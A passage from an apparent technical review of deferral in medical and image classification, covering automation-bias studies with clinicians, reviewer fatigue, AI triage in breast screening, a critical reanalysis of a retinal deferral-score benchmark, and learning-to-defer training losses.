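With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of images, which is better than the classifier's 50% but far below the 96.1% in the records. Most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the images, although the participants were also not the original volunteers. An evaluation that applied the historical average to these images would have made the benefit of deferring them look several times larger than it was.

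Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a hard image and concentrated more, but they did not measure effort. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the deferral note, they were right on only 41.9% of images, which is worse than guessing. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy more than correct ones raised it, because people already tended to get the same images right as the classifier.

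In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a larger test with 259 hospital clinicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have more than one of these conditions. Clinicians judged the first three cases without software. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the software's predictions or only some, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the rest.

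The software withheld every wrong prediction, and about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. These are the results for the diagnoses it would withhold:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

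The last two columns are false positive and false negative rates. Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without software. The rise in the false negative rate from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had been required to confirm that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on display may have drawn attention away from the deferred conditions. Clinicians who had never used such software accounted for most of the rise in missed treatments, which was 13 points for them and 2 points for experienced users, but the study was too small to test that difference.

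The cases without software always came first, and missed treatments then rose by about the same amount whether clinicians saw a wrong prediction or a deferral. Part of the rise may therefore be due to something other than the message, such as the order of the cases. The comparison between the two randomised groups does not have this problem, and it shows that deferral prevented unneeded treatments but not missed ones.

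Missed cases are the costly errors for the retinal clinic. If the same 11-point rise occurred there, specialists would miss 11 more of every 100 critical patients deferred to them. At the earlier cost of 20 per miss, those misses would add 220, equal to the fees for 440 reviews. Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message helped, but Jabbour and colleagues found signs that it can harm, so the clinic would have to test its own wording on its own specialists. However, both studies suggest hiding the classifier's prediction on deferred cases.

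### Tired reviewers

The causal framework assumes that deferring one case does not affect the decision on another. A long list of deferred cases can break that assumption, because reviewers get tired.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy women the radiologists correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In the first example, a similar drop in the reviewers' performance on the deferred cases, from 80% to 70%, would make them no better than the classifier, and deferral would gain nothing.

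Mou and colleagues also found that nine CIFAR-10 annotators who passed the attention checks were more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. The researchers picked these nine because their accuracy fell, so the figure shows that large drops happen, but not that they are typical.

They then compared an ordinary learned deferral policy with policies that also account for time in the session and the reviewer's recent accuracy. With simulated reviewers based on three annotators' accuracy curves, these policies raised system accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when in the session accuracy usually falls. Removing all feedback on the reviewer's recent answers lowered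 accuracy by at most 0.36 points, unless the reviewer departed from the usual pattern.

Their X-ray experiment also showed gains, but they had exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so it is poor evidence of how much a hospital would gain. A simpler precaution is to record the time of each review and report reviewers' accuracy by hour of the shift, because measuring specialists only in the morning, when they are fresh, will overestimate the system's accuracy.

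### Evidence from breast-cancer screening

Breast screening suits deferral because two radiologists often read each mammogram and very few of the women screened have cancer. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed "decision referral" and evaluated it on past examinations. Software decides the examinations it classifies with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest.

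Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule on 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch screening programme. The original screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers), according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The software cleared or recalled a woman by itself when it was confident, and otherwise two radiologists read the examination. One version of the uncertainty score was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region, according to Healthcare in Europe. With two classes, this entropy ranks cases in the same order as MaxProb.

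*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations, with cancer detection and recalls comparable to ordinary double reading. With the entropy score, the policy would have missed one cancer that the original screening found, in a 52-year-old woman. One of the researchers says in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release that it is not yet possible to send women home without a radiologist looking at their mammogram.

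The radiologists in that study made their decisions between 2003 and 2018, before any software had chosen which examinations they read. The result therefore depends on the assumption that they would decide the same way when reading only the examinations the classifier is uncertain about.

Other screening studies rank examinations by risk of cancer instead of by uncertainty. The two rankings are similar because nearly all examinations have a low probability of cancer, and among those, higher risk means more uncertainty. They differ for obvious cancers, which a risk ranking sends to radiologists but an uncertainty ranking may leave to the software.

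*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied risk scores from 1 to 10 to 122,969 past examinations in Norway. The study compared several rules with ordinary double reading:

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every examination | 3.2% | 0.61% |
| Software clears scores 1 to 5 | 2.6% | 0.60% |
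| Software clears scores 1 to 9 | 1.2% | 0.53% |

The first automated rule would halve the reading workload and miss roughly a dozen of about 750 cancers. The second would miss about a hundred. These counts are also based on past readings, so they cannot account for any change in how radiologists behave.

A prospective study in *Nature Medicine* put such a policy into use. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that software excluded low-risk mammograms and radiologists read only about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%. The increase in detection most likely came from radiologists finding more cancers in the mammograms they read, because excluding the others could not have raised it. A simulation that reused the radiologists' old decisions would have shown no increase.

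## Ten deferral scores compared on retinal images

Retinopathy grading can show whether a deferral policy gains from knowing which classes are in doubt, because two of the four grades in the running example call for treatment and two do not. Breast screening cannot show this because its only outcomes are cancer and no cancer. In a study published in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Toure and Stephens compared ten deferral scores on the same images and predictions.

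### How the study worked

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) measures a model on the images left after the most uncertain ones go to an expert. Toure and Stephens followed this design but counted missed critical cases instead of all errors.

The 39,970 photographs came from EyePACS (35,108), APTOS 2019 (3,662) and Messidor-2 (1,200). The researchers shrank each image to 256 × 256 pixels and used 28,018 for training, 4,004 for validation and 7,948 for testing.

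The classifier was a Bayesian version of EfficientNet-B4, a widely used image network. To keep the number of parameters down, the researchers wrote large weight matrices as products of two thin ones, a method from their own paper *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026). All ten scores used the same 30 passes per image.

The classifier was fairly weak. It recognised essentially none of the mild cases, and its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.65. (This measures agreement with the true grades, penalising each error by the square of the distance between the grades, and 1 is perfect.) Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, reported about 0.80 for several networks on EyePACS images. They used five grades, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a clinic could probably start from a better classifier,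 and the deferral scores might then rank differently.

The main measure was the critical false negative rate, the share of critical images left to the classifier that it grades as safe. Grading a Grade 3 image as Grade 2 does not count as a miss. Toure and Stephens computed the rate at 200 coverages and took the area under the curve, so a lower area is meant to indicate a safer policy.

### Results with the Bayesian network

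| Score | Area under the critical false negative rate | Rate at 80% coverage | Accuracy on kept images at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest critical C_k | 0.285 | 0.302 | 0.827 |
| Sum of the critical C_k | 0.327 | 0.321 | 0.831 |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.335 | 0.840 |
| MI | 0.436 | 0.339 | 0.838 |
| One-vs-all MI, critical grades | 0.452 | 0.367 | 0.838 |
| Summed variance, all grades | 0.457 | 0.341 | 0.840 |
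| Entropy of the mean | 0.604 | 0.401 | 0.842 |
| Largest critical variance | 0.606 | 0.379 | 0.842 |
| MaxProb | 0.639 | 0.439 | 0.846 |
| Summed variance, critical grades | 0.650 | 0.409 | 0.843 |

The best score was the larger of C_2 and C_3, the epistemic contributions of the two critical grades. Its area was 35% smaller than MI's and less than half of MaxProb's.

Targeting the critical grades did not generally help. Summed variance did much worse when it covered only the critical grades (0.650) than when it covered all four (0.457), and one-vs-all MI did slightly worse than plain MI. CBEC, which measures how probability shifts between safe and critical grades from sample to sample, beat MI in 95% of bootstrap resamples, just short of the 97.5% that Toure and Stephens required for significance. Only the two scores built directly on the critical C_k clearly beat MI.

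In the last column, the ranking is almost exactly reversed. The largest critical C_k gave the lowest accuracy of the ten scores, and MaxProb gave the highest. Accuracy was 0.794 without deferral, and MaxProb raised it by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the largest critical C_k. On the 6,358 images kept at 80% coverage, MaxProb left about 120 fewer wrong grades. It also had a smaller area under the ordinary error-rate curve (0.126 against 0.143).

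Targeting critical classes reduces overall accuracy somewhat in Toure and Stephens's figures, although they say it does not. A clinic might accept the loss, since many of the extra errors may be harmless. For instance, the classifier graded 497 of the 587 mild cases as healthy, and none of those mistakes would cause a patient to miss treatment.

### A one-number score that ties the winner

A footnote gives an area of 0.284 for the two-group MI described earlier, which uses only the total probabilities of the safe and the critical grades. The area for the largest critical C_k was 0.285, and the two-group MI did better in 49.5% of the bootstrap resamples.

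Toure and Stephens left it out of the main comparison because it is not part of their C_k framework and because of the numerical failure mentioned earlier. That failure is easy to fix. The formula contains terms such as 0 × ln 0, which are 0 by convention but cause an error unless the programmer handles them.

Ordinary MI on four grades had an area of 0.436, and merging the grades into two groups before computing MI reduced it to 0.284. The tie means that, on this network, a list of which grades are critical was enough to get the whole gain, without splitting MI into a contribution for each class, dividing by the mean or checking for skewness.

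### Other sources of samples

Toure and Stephens repeated the comparison with two other sources of posterior samples. One was an ordinary EfficientNet-B4 with dropout before its last layer, run 30 times. The other was an ensemble of five networks that they fine-tuned separately from the same trained backbone. The table gives the area under the critical false negative rate.

| Score | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
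|---|---|---|---|
| Largest critical C_k | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Sum of the critical C_k | 0.327 | 0.436 | 0.406 |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| MI | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.604 | 0.249 | Not reported |
| MaxProb | 0.639 | 0.268 | Not reported |

With dropout, the largest critical C_k fell from first place to fifth, nearly tied with MI. CBEC had the lowest area, followed by entropy and MaxProb, which had been among the worst scores on the Bayesian network. At 80% coverage, entropy did better than CBEC (0.294 against 0.316).

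With the ensemble, MI beat both C_k scores, and CBEC beat MI by a wide margin. Toure and Stephens compared only MI and the per-class scores here, leaving out entropy and MaxProb. Given the dropout results, that is a large gap, because either might have come close to CBEC or beaten it.

Toure and Stephens attribute the dropout result to the skewness of its samples, which makes C_k unreliable for the severe grade. They advise using the largest critical C_k when the skewness check mostly passes and CBEC when it doesn't. The ensemble is a counterexample, because its samples passed the check for Grade 3 on 85% of images, yet CBEC did better than C_k, with an area little more than half as large. A clinic following the advice would have chosen C_k, which did worse than even plain MI. Toure and Stephens acknowledge that CBEC must be picking up something else there.

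The dropout network was also more accurate on the images that were not deferred. At 80% coverage, its accuracy ranged from 0.854 to 0.874 across the ten scores, while the Bayesian network's best was 0.846. A clinic choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the dropout network. With that network, C_k has no advantage over entropy, which doesn't require a measure of disagreement.

### Counting the missed cases

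A rate of 0.302 against 0.339 or 0.401 looks like a substantial difference in patient safety. The arithmetic below uses the published tables to convert these rates into numbers of missed cases, which Toure and Stephens do not report.

Without deferral, the classifier missed 655 of the 1,777 critical images, a rate of 0.369. MaxProb's rate at 80% coverage was 0.439, so by this measure a clinic that used MaxProb to send a fifth of its images to specialists would be worse off than one that sent none. Entropy and the two critical-variance scores also had rates above 0.369.

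Deferring one photograph does not change the classifier's grade for another, so deferral cannot add to the 655 misses.

To get the counts, multiply each rate by the number of critical images that the policy kept. Toure and Stephens give that number, or the share deferred, for three of the scores at 80% coverage:

- The largest critical C_k kept 1,293 critical images, and 1,293 × 0.302 is about 390 misses.
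- MI kept 1,183, and 1,183 × 0.339 is about 401.
- Entropy deferred 42.1% of the critical images, so it kept about 1,029, and 1,029 × 0.401 is about 413.

| Policy | Critical images kept | Critical false negative rate | Misses left | Misses as a share of all 1,777 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 1,777 | 0.369 | 655 | 36.9% |
| Random deferral of a fifth | 1,422 | 0.369 | 524 | 29.5% |
| Entropy | 1,029 | 0.401 | 413 | 23.2% |
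| MI | 1,183 | 0.339 | 401 | 22.6% |
| Largest critical C_k | 1,293 | 0.302 | 390 | 22.0% |

Compared with the largest critical C_k, entropy has a rate a third higher but leaves only 6% more misses, and MI leaves 3% more. All three policies do far better than random deferral, but they still leave more than a fifth of the critical patients with a safe grade and no specialist review.

The differences are also small compared with the sampling error. Toure and Stephens report the rate of 0.302 with ±0.013 and call such figures confidence intervals, but 0.013 (about 17 misses) is about one standard error for a proportion of that size among 1,293 images. Comparing two scores on the same resamples would estimate the gap more precisely, but they did this for the areas and not for the misses at 80% coverage.

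The paper doesn't give the number of critical images that MaxProb kept. With a rate of 0.439, MaxProb would have had to defer half of all critical images to get down to 390 misses, so it probably kept more critical images than the best score did.

The largest critical C_k also leaves more errors of other kinds. The accuracies in the main table imply that it left about 1,100 errors in all, against about 1,030 for MI, so its 11 fewer misses came with about 80 more false alarms and confusions within a group. At the costs used earlier, the 11 fewer misses lower the total cost by 220, at 20 each. The 80 other errors raise it by about 80 if they are all confusions within a group, at 1 each, and by about 240 if they are all false alarms, at 3 each. It therefore isn't clear that C_k beats even plain MI.

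The same recalculation isn't possible for the areas, because 80% is the only coverage at which Toure and Stephens report how many critical images were left to the classifier. The scores may differ more in misses when specialists can review half of the images.

### Why the rate and the count disagree

Critical images fall into two kinds. The classifier graded 655 of them as safe, which are the misses, and correctly placed the other 1,122 among the critical grades. The critical false negative rate is therefore

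misses kept / (misses kept + correctly flagged images kept).

A policy can lower this rate by deferring more misses or fewer correctly flagged images, but only the first reduces the number of patients who go home untreated.

| Score | Misses deferred | Correctly flagged critical images deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 242 of 655 (37%) | 506 of 1,122 (45%) |
| MI | 254 of 655 (39%) | 340 of 1,122 (30%) |
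| Largest critical C_k | 265 of 655 (40%) | 219 of 1,122 (20%) |

The three scores find the misses almost equally well but differ in how often they send a specialist an image that the classifier has already flagged as critical. Entropy does this 506 times, and each such deferral shrinks the denominator and raises the rate. C_k does it much less often because it divides by the mean, which makes the score small for a grade with a high mean probability. The very poor results for variance restricted to the critical grades may have the same cause. The variance of a grade's probability can be largest when the mean is near 0.5, so the score tends to defer images that the classifier is already likely to call critical.

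The effect is extreme at low coverage. Suppose a policy keeps only the 2,000 photographs that the classifier most confidently grades as healthy, and one of them shows moderate disease. The classifier has missed one case in 2,000 photographs, but the critical false negative rate is 100% because that was the only critical image kept. Something like this must explain MaxProb's area of 0.639. Its rate was 0.369 at full coverage and 0.439 at 80% coverage, so the average below 80% must be about 0.70.

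For patients, the rate is the chance that someone with critical disease gets a safe grade, given that no specialist looked at the photograph. It is a poor way to compare policies because each policy leaves a different group of patients without specialist review. Dividing the misses by all 1,777 critical images keeps the denominator fixed. Generalized risk does the same by dividing errors by all cases.

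Human error is a better reason not to defer correctly flagged images. A specialist may miss the disease in a patient whom the classifier has already flagged. If specialists miss 10% of the critical images they receive, entropy's 748 deferred critical images add about 75 misses, MI's 594 add about 59 and C_k's 484 add about 48. Total misses are then 487, 460 and 439, and C_k's lead over MI grows from 11 misses to 21. A measure of the final decisions includes these added misses directly, and the clinic can use its own specialists' error rate instead of an assumed 10%.

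### A trivial policy that does well on the metric

You can test a metric by applying it to a policy that nobody would want. Suppose the clinic uses no uncertainty score, never defers an image that the classifier grades as critical, and defers images at random from the rest until the specialists have no time left.

The classifier graded 6,599 test images as healthy and almost none as mild, so it graded about 1,349 as critical. At 80% coverage, the policy keeps all 1,349 and fills the remaining 5,009 places from the 6,599 images graded healthy, which is 75.9% of them. It therefore keeps 75.9% of the misses, or about 497, together with all 1,122 correctly flagged critical images. Its critical false negative rate is

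497 / (497 + 1,122) = 0.307.

Only the largest critical C_k has a lower rate on the Bayesian network, at 0.302. But the trivial policy leaves 107 more misses than C_k and only 27 fewer than deferring a fifth of the images at random. Accuracy on the kept images is about 0.786, lower than with no deferral.

Its area is better still. Up to a coverage of 17%, the policy keeps only images graded as critical, so it has no misses and the rate is 0. Above that, let f be the share of the healthy-graded images that it keeps. The rate is 655f / (1,122 + 655f), and its average as f goes from 0 to 1 is

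1 − (1,122/655) × ln(1 + 655/1,122) = 0.212.

This applies to the remaining 83% of the coverage range, so the area is 0.83 × 0.212, or about 0.176. The best of the ten scores had an area of 0.285, so a policy that ignores uncertainty and chooses its reviews largely at random beats all ten on the study's main measure.

C_k finds more misses than chance would, so it isn't useless. But the area reflects both finding misses and keeping the images already flagged as critical, and a policy can get an excellent result from the second alone.

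### The missing baseline

None of the ten scores uses the most obvious class-aware number, the predictive mean summed over the critical classes, μ_2 + μ_3. This sum is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the patient needs treatment. If the classifier grades the image as healthy or mild, the sum is also the estimated chance of a miss, and ranking by it amounts to ranking by expected loss with every other error assigned zero loss.

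An image that the classifier already grades as critical can't be a miss, so its score should be set to 0. Otherwise, the clearest cases of disease would come first and use up most of the 1,590 reviews, much as ranking by cancer risk sends obvious tumours to radiologists. The classifier would miss nearly every critical image left, giving a critical false negative rate close to 100%.

With the adjustment, the baseline would keep every image graded as critical, as the trivial policy does, and order the rest by risk instead of at random. If that order is better than random at every coverage, the baseline's area must be below 0.176, but this would prove little given how the area behaves. The informative comparison is how many misses remain after the same number of reviews, and the largest critical C_k left about 390.

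If the baseline left 390 or fewer, the classifier's ordinary probabilities would be enough, and the clinic could run one network once instead of making 30 passes. If C_k left clearly fewer, disagreement among the samples would contain information about misses that the mean lacks. This is possible, since average MI was about 0.025 on the moderate cases graded as healthy, compared with 0.012 on healthy eyes graded correctly. But μ_2 + μ_3 is probably higher on the missed cases too, so only a direct comparison can show whether the disagreement adds information.

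Baselines of this kind have a precedent in retinal grading. Jaskari and colleagues derived a one-number score, QWK-Risk, from the predictive mean and the penalties in quadratic weighted kappa, so that confusing distant grades counts for more. They compared it with entropy for nine kinds of Bayesian network and a standard network, using three public collections and images from a Finnish hospital district. The table gives the kappa on the kept images for an ensemble of ordinary networks:

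| Trained on, tested on | Score | No referral | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish hospital, same hospital | Entropy | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Finnish hospital, same hospital | QWK-Risk | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| EyePACS, APTOS | Entropy | 0.854 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| EyePACS, APTOS | QWK-Risk | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.623 |

On the hospital's own images, the cost-aware score gave large gains, while entropy made results worse. On APTOS, the result was the reverse. The APTOS images come from India, while the EyePACS images come from the United States. Expected cost is calculated from predicted probabilities, which may be wrong for a new population. Jaskari and colleagues also suggest that graders in different places follow different conventions.

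However, part of the swing may come from the measure. Kappa on the kept images depends on which grades remain, so it can fall when a policy defers most of the diseased eyes, even if there are also fewer errors. The critical false negative rate has the same weakness.

### MI in other retinal studies

Toure and Stephens compare against MI in their headline result, and MI was the best one-number score in the main table on the Bayesian network. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that MI is a weak baseline in general. Both studies use only two classes, patients who need a referral and patients who don't, so they cannot test per-class scores.

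Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, used RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images, and trained only a new Bayesian final layer. On 1,878 images from a collection called DDR, the classifier missed 129 referable cases without deferral. Deferring a random fifth would leave about 103. These are the counts at 80% coverage:

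| Score | Misses left | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb or entropy | 72 | 194 |
| Variance | 75 | 224 |
| MI | 83 | 223 |

MaxProb and entropy gave the same result, as they always do with two classes. MI left the most misses, and it also left more false alarms than MaxProb. Mardhani publishes the counts, so readers can see this without recalculating anything.

*Beyond Accuracy* found the same order when it counted all errors. For diabetic retinopathy with one pretrained network, MI from an ensemble of five final layers had an AURC of 0.216, while entropy from the same five layers had 0.165 and MaxProb from a single layer had 0.167. The other two models in the benchmark gave similar or larger gaps. No score was best in every case. Variation in predictions across rotated and otherwise altered copies of an image often did much better than MaxProb for glaucoma and macular degeneration,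 but worse for diabetic retinopathy.

So a 35% improvement over MI would not necessarily be an improvement over the best one-number score available to a clinic. Toure and Stephens' own results with dropout support this, since entropy and MaxProb both had much lower areas than MI.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A study that compared class-aware and one-number scores along the following lines would avoid these problems.

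1. Use one model and one set of predictions for all the scores, so that only the order of the cases differs. Toure and Stephens did this within each of their three comparisons. A policy that changes the predictions can still appear, but as a separate entry. Mardhani, for example, lowered the probability at which a classifier calls an image referable. At a threshold of 0.03 it missed no cases, but it raised 928 false alarms among about 1,034 patients who did not need a referral.

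2. Give every policy the same number of reviews, and choose that number from the specialists' actual capacity before looking at the results. An area over all coverages can go beside this result but shouldn't replace it.

3. Include a cost-aware one-number score computed from the predictive mean. The chance of a miss, with the adjustment described above, is enough if only missed critical cases matter. Otherwise the study should use expected cost with a published table of costs. The two-group MI belongs in the comparison as well, because it uses the division into safe and critical grades without per-class contributions.

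4. Publish counts beside rates. For each policy, four numbers cover the critical images: how many the classifier graded as safe and how many as critical, among those kept and among those deferred. The same four numbers for the safe images give the false alarms. With these eight counts, readers can calculate the critical false negative rate, the misses per patient screened or the total cost at their own prices.

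5. Repeat the comparison with several sources of posterior samples, and include every score each time. The order of the scores changed completely between the Bayesian network and dropout, so a result from one source says little about another. Where a rule chooses between scores, such as the skewness check, the researchers should apply it on validation images and report the misses left by whichever score it picks.

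6. Add random deferral and at least one trivial policy, such as never deferring an image graded as critical. If the trivial policy comes out near the top, the measure needs replacing before anyone draws conclusions about the scores. For the retinal study, this check requires only the confusion matrix and a few lines of arithmetic.

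## Thresholding a score or learning when to defer

An uncertainty score describes only the classifier's output, not the person who receives the case. Learned deferral accounts for that person by training the deferral decision on records of how people answered. The system can then classify a doubtful case itself if the person usually gets such cases wrong too.

### Training with a "defer" class

The aim is to minimise the errors of the whole system. The loss for a case is 1 if whoever decides it, classifier or human, gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. A network cannot learn from this loss directly, because a small change to its weights usually changes no decisions and so leaves the loss unchanged. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, add that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even in simple settings,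 so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Researchers train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, also minimises the real loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two classes.

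Their network has one extra output. For the retinal clinic that makes five, one for each grade and one for "defer". The softmax function turns the five raw outputs into positive shares that sum to one, and the system defers when "defer" has the largest share. Training needs the true grade y of each photograph and the grade that the specialist gave it. The loss for one photograph is

loss = −ln q_y − h · ln q_defer,

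where q is an output's share and h is 1 if the specialist was right and 0 if not.

Suppose a photograph shows Grade 2 and the network currently favours Grade 0. The last two columns give the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to each raw output:

| Output | Current share | Specialist was right | Specialist was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
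| Grade 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Grade 2 (true) | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Grade 3 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Defer | 0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |

The loss is 2.77 if the specialist was right and 1.39 if not. The training step raises the score for the true grade in both cases, but it raises the score for "defer" only if the specialist was right.

Over many similar photographs, the shares become proportional to the probability of each grade and the specialist's accuracy. The photograph from the start has grade probabilities of 0.55, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. If the specialist is right on 80% of such images, these probabilities and the 0.8 add up to 1.8. The share for Grade 0 is 0.55/1.8 = 0.31 and the share for "defer" is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the system defers. If the specialist is right on only 50%, the shares are 0.37 and 0.33, and the system keeps its prediction. This is the ideal rule for a fallible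 human, and nobody has to choose a threshold to get it.

### What later versions repair

The specialist's accuracy can be calculated from the "defer" share as q_defer / (1 − q_defer). In the example, 0.444/0.556 gives 80%. But if an overconfident network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 150%. Any share above one half gives an accuracy above 100%, and Cao and colleagues report that this happens often. Capping the estimate at 100% doesn't help much, because it still overstates the accuracy of a specialist who sometimes makes mistakes.

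One-vs-all training fixes this by treating each output as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is this Grade 0?" or "Would the specialist be right?". Each answer is a probability between 0 and 1, but the probabilities of the four grades need not add up to one. Cao and colleagues attributed the original problem to treating "defer" as just another class. Their asymmetric version keeps the softmax for the grades and uses a separate output to estimate the specialist's accuracy.

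Consistency is a guarantee for networks of unlimited flexibility, so *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses networks of limited flexibility. If some network of the chosen type could avoid all errors with the human's help, minimising the surrogate loss over that type should find such a network. Neither the original softmax loss nor the one-vs-all loss guarantees this. The paper gives a loss that does and is still consistent.

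All of these train the classifier and the deferral rule together. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) contrasts them with two-stage methods, which leave an existing classifier fixed and train only the rule. A clinic can use a two-stage method with a classifier it bought, and training the rule cannot make that classifier worse. The clinic does give up a possible benefit of joint training, which can teach the classifier to concentrate on the cases that the human finds hard.

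### Several experts

The usual way to extend learning to defer to several reviewers is to add a "defer" output for each reviewer and a loss term for each reviewer who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives too much weight to cases that many reviewers get right. If six of eight reviewers graded a photograph correctly, it contributes seven loss terms where ordinary training has one, so it gets seven times the weight. Photographs that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where it hardly matters who decides.

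Another method rewards only the correct reviewer with the highest current score on each case. Because the shares must sum to one, this lowers the shares of the other correct reviewers, and one who starts slightly behind can fall further behind at every step. In a simulation with a rare specialist, this method never chose the specialist on cases that a rival also got right.

Montreuil and colleagues separate the two problems. They train the classifier with its ordinary loss, add an independent yes-or-no prediction of whether each expert will be right, and compare the results only when a decision is due. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. The table gives system accuracy:

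| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| One correct expert rewarded | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |

The last two methods did worse than never deferring. With asymmetric softmax, adding experts lowered the classifier's own accuracy, from 83.1% with 8 experts to 68.0% with 32. With recorded answers from real annotators, it fell further, from 89.0% with 5 annotators to 47.0% with 20.

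Separate predictions gained only about one point over the classifier alone. On the forest-type data, with five other models as the experts, the system was right on 93.4% of cases and its own classifier on 94.1%. If both figures cover all the test cases, the system would have been more accurate without deferring any.

The most successful method in these tests is also close to a threshold policy. It defers when the ordinary MaxProb score exceeds the predicted error of the best available expert, so the cutoff varies from case to case.

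### Experts who change over time

An expert's accuracy can also change after training. Mou and colleagues also tested the policies for tired reviewers described earlier on hate speech, simulating three patterns of reviewer accuracy: steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice. The version that used the reviewer's record raised system accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points over ordinary learned deferral. They point out that a system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on deferred cases, so a system that rarely defers cannot detect that a tired reviewer has recovered.

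Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, describe a system that keeps learning in use while experts come and go. After each case, it finds out only whether the action it chose was right, so it makes some choices at random to gather evidence about the other actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the total excess loss over the best fixed policy grows no faster than T^(2/3) after T cases. The bound on the average excess per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold.

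They tested it on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, each reliable on two of four topics. In the hardest version, the topics each expert was reliable on shifted, and experts were sometimes unavailable. The system still sent articles mostly to experts who could classify them. But the exploration rate, the probability of choosing at random, was one half for the first 400 articles and still 10% at the ten-thousandth. The random choices include the class labels, so a clinic that used this method would give some patients a random grade. Sending a random sample of photographs to specialists would be a safer way to gather evidence, though the proof doesn't cover it.

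### When a threshold is enough

Learning a rule is worthwhile only if a plain threshold falls short. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* studies this for a small classifier that passes cases to a larger one. Thresholding the first model's confidence works as well as the ideal rule if the cases with lower confidence are also those where passing them on reduces the expected error more. This is guaranteed when the first model's probabilities are accurate and the second model's chance of error is the same on every case. A specialist who misgrades 5% of photographs of every kind meets the second condition, as does one who is never wrong.

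The researchers compared thresholds with a small network that uses the first model's probabilities to predict, without running the second model, how well the second model will do. They trained the network on held-out cases and tested three situations in which the threshold should fail.

In the first case, the second model was a specialist, trained on all the dog images in ImageNet but only a small percentage of the other images. A threshold on the first model's confidence sent the specialist difficult images of every kind, including many on which it was worse than the first model. The learned rule sent it mainly dogs and improved accuracy, especially when few cases could be deferred.

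In the second experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Neither model could learn those classes, so passing their images to the second model had no benefit. The threshold still passed them on because the first model had low confidence in them, but the learned rule did not.

The third was a change in the mix of cases between training and test. Most classes had 50 training images each and the rest had 500, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, and the learned rule sent it more images from those classes.

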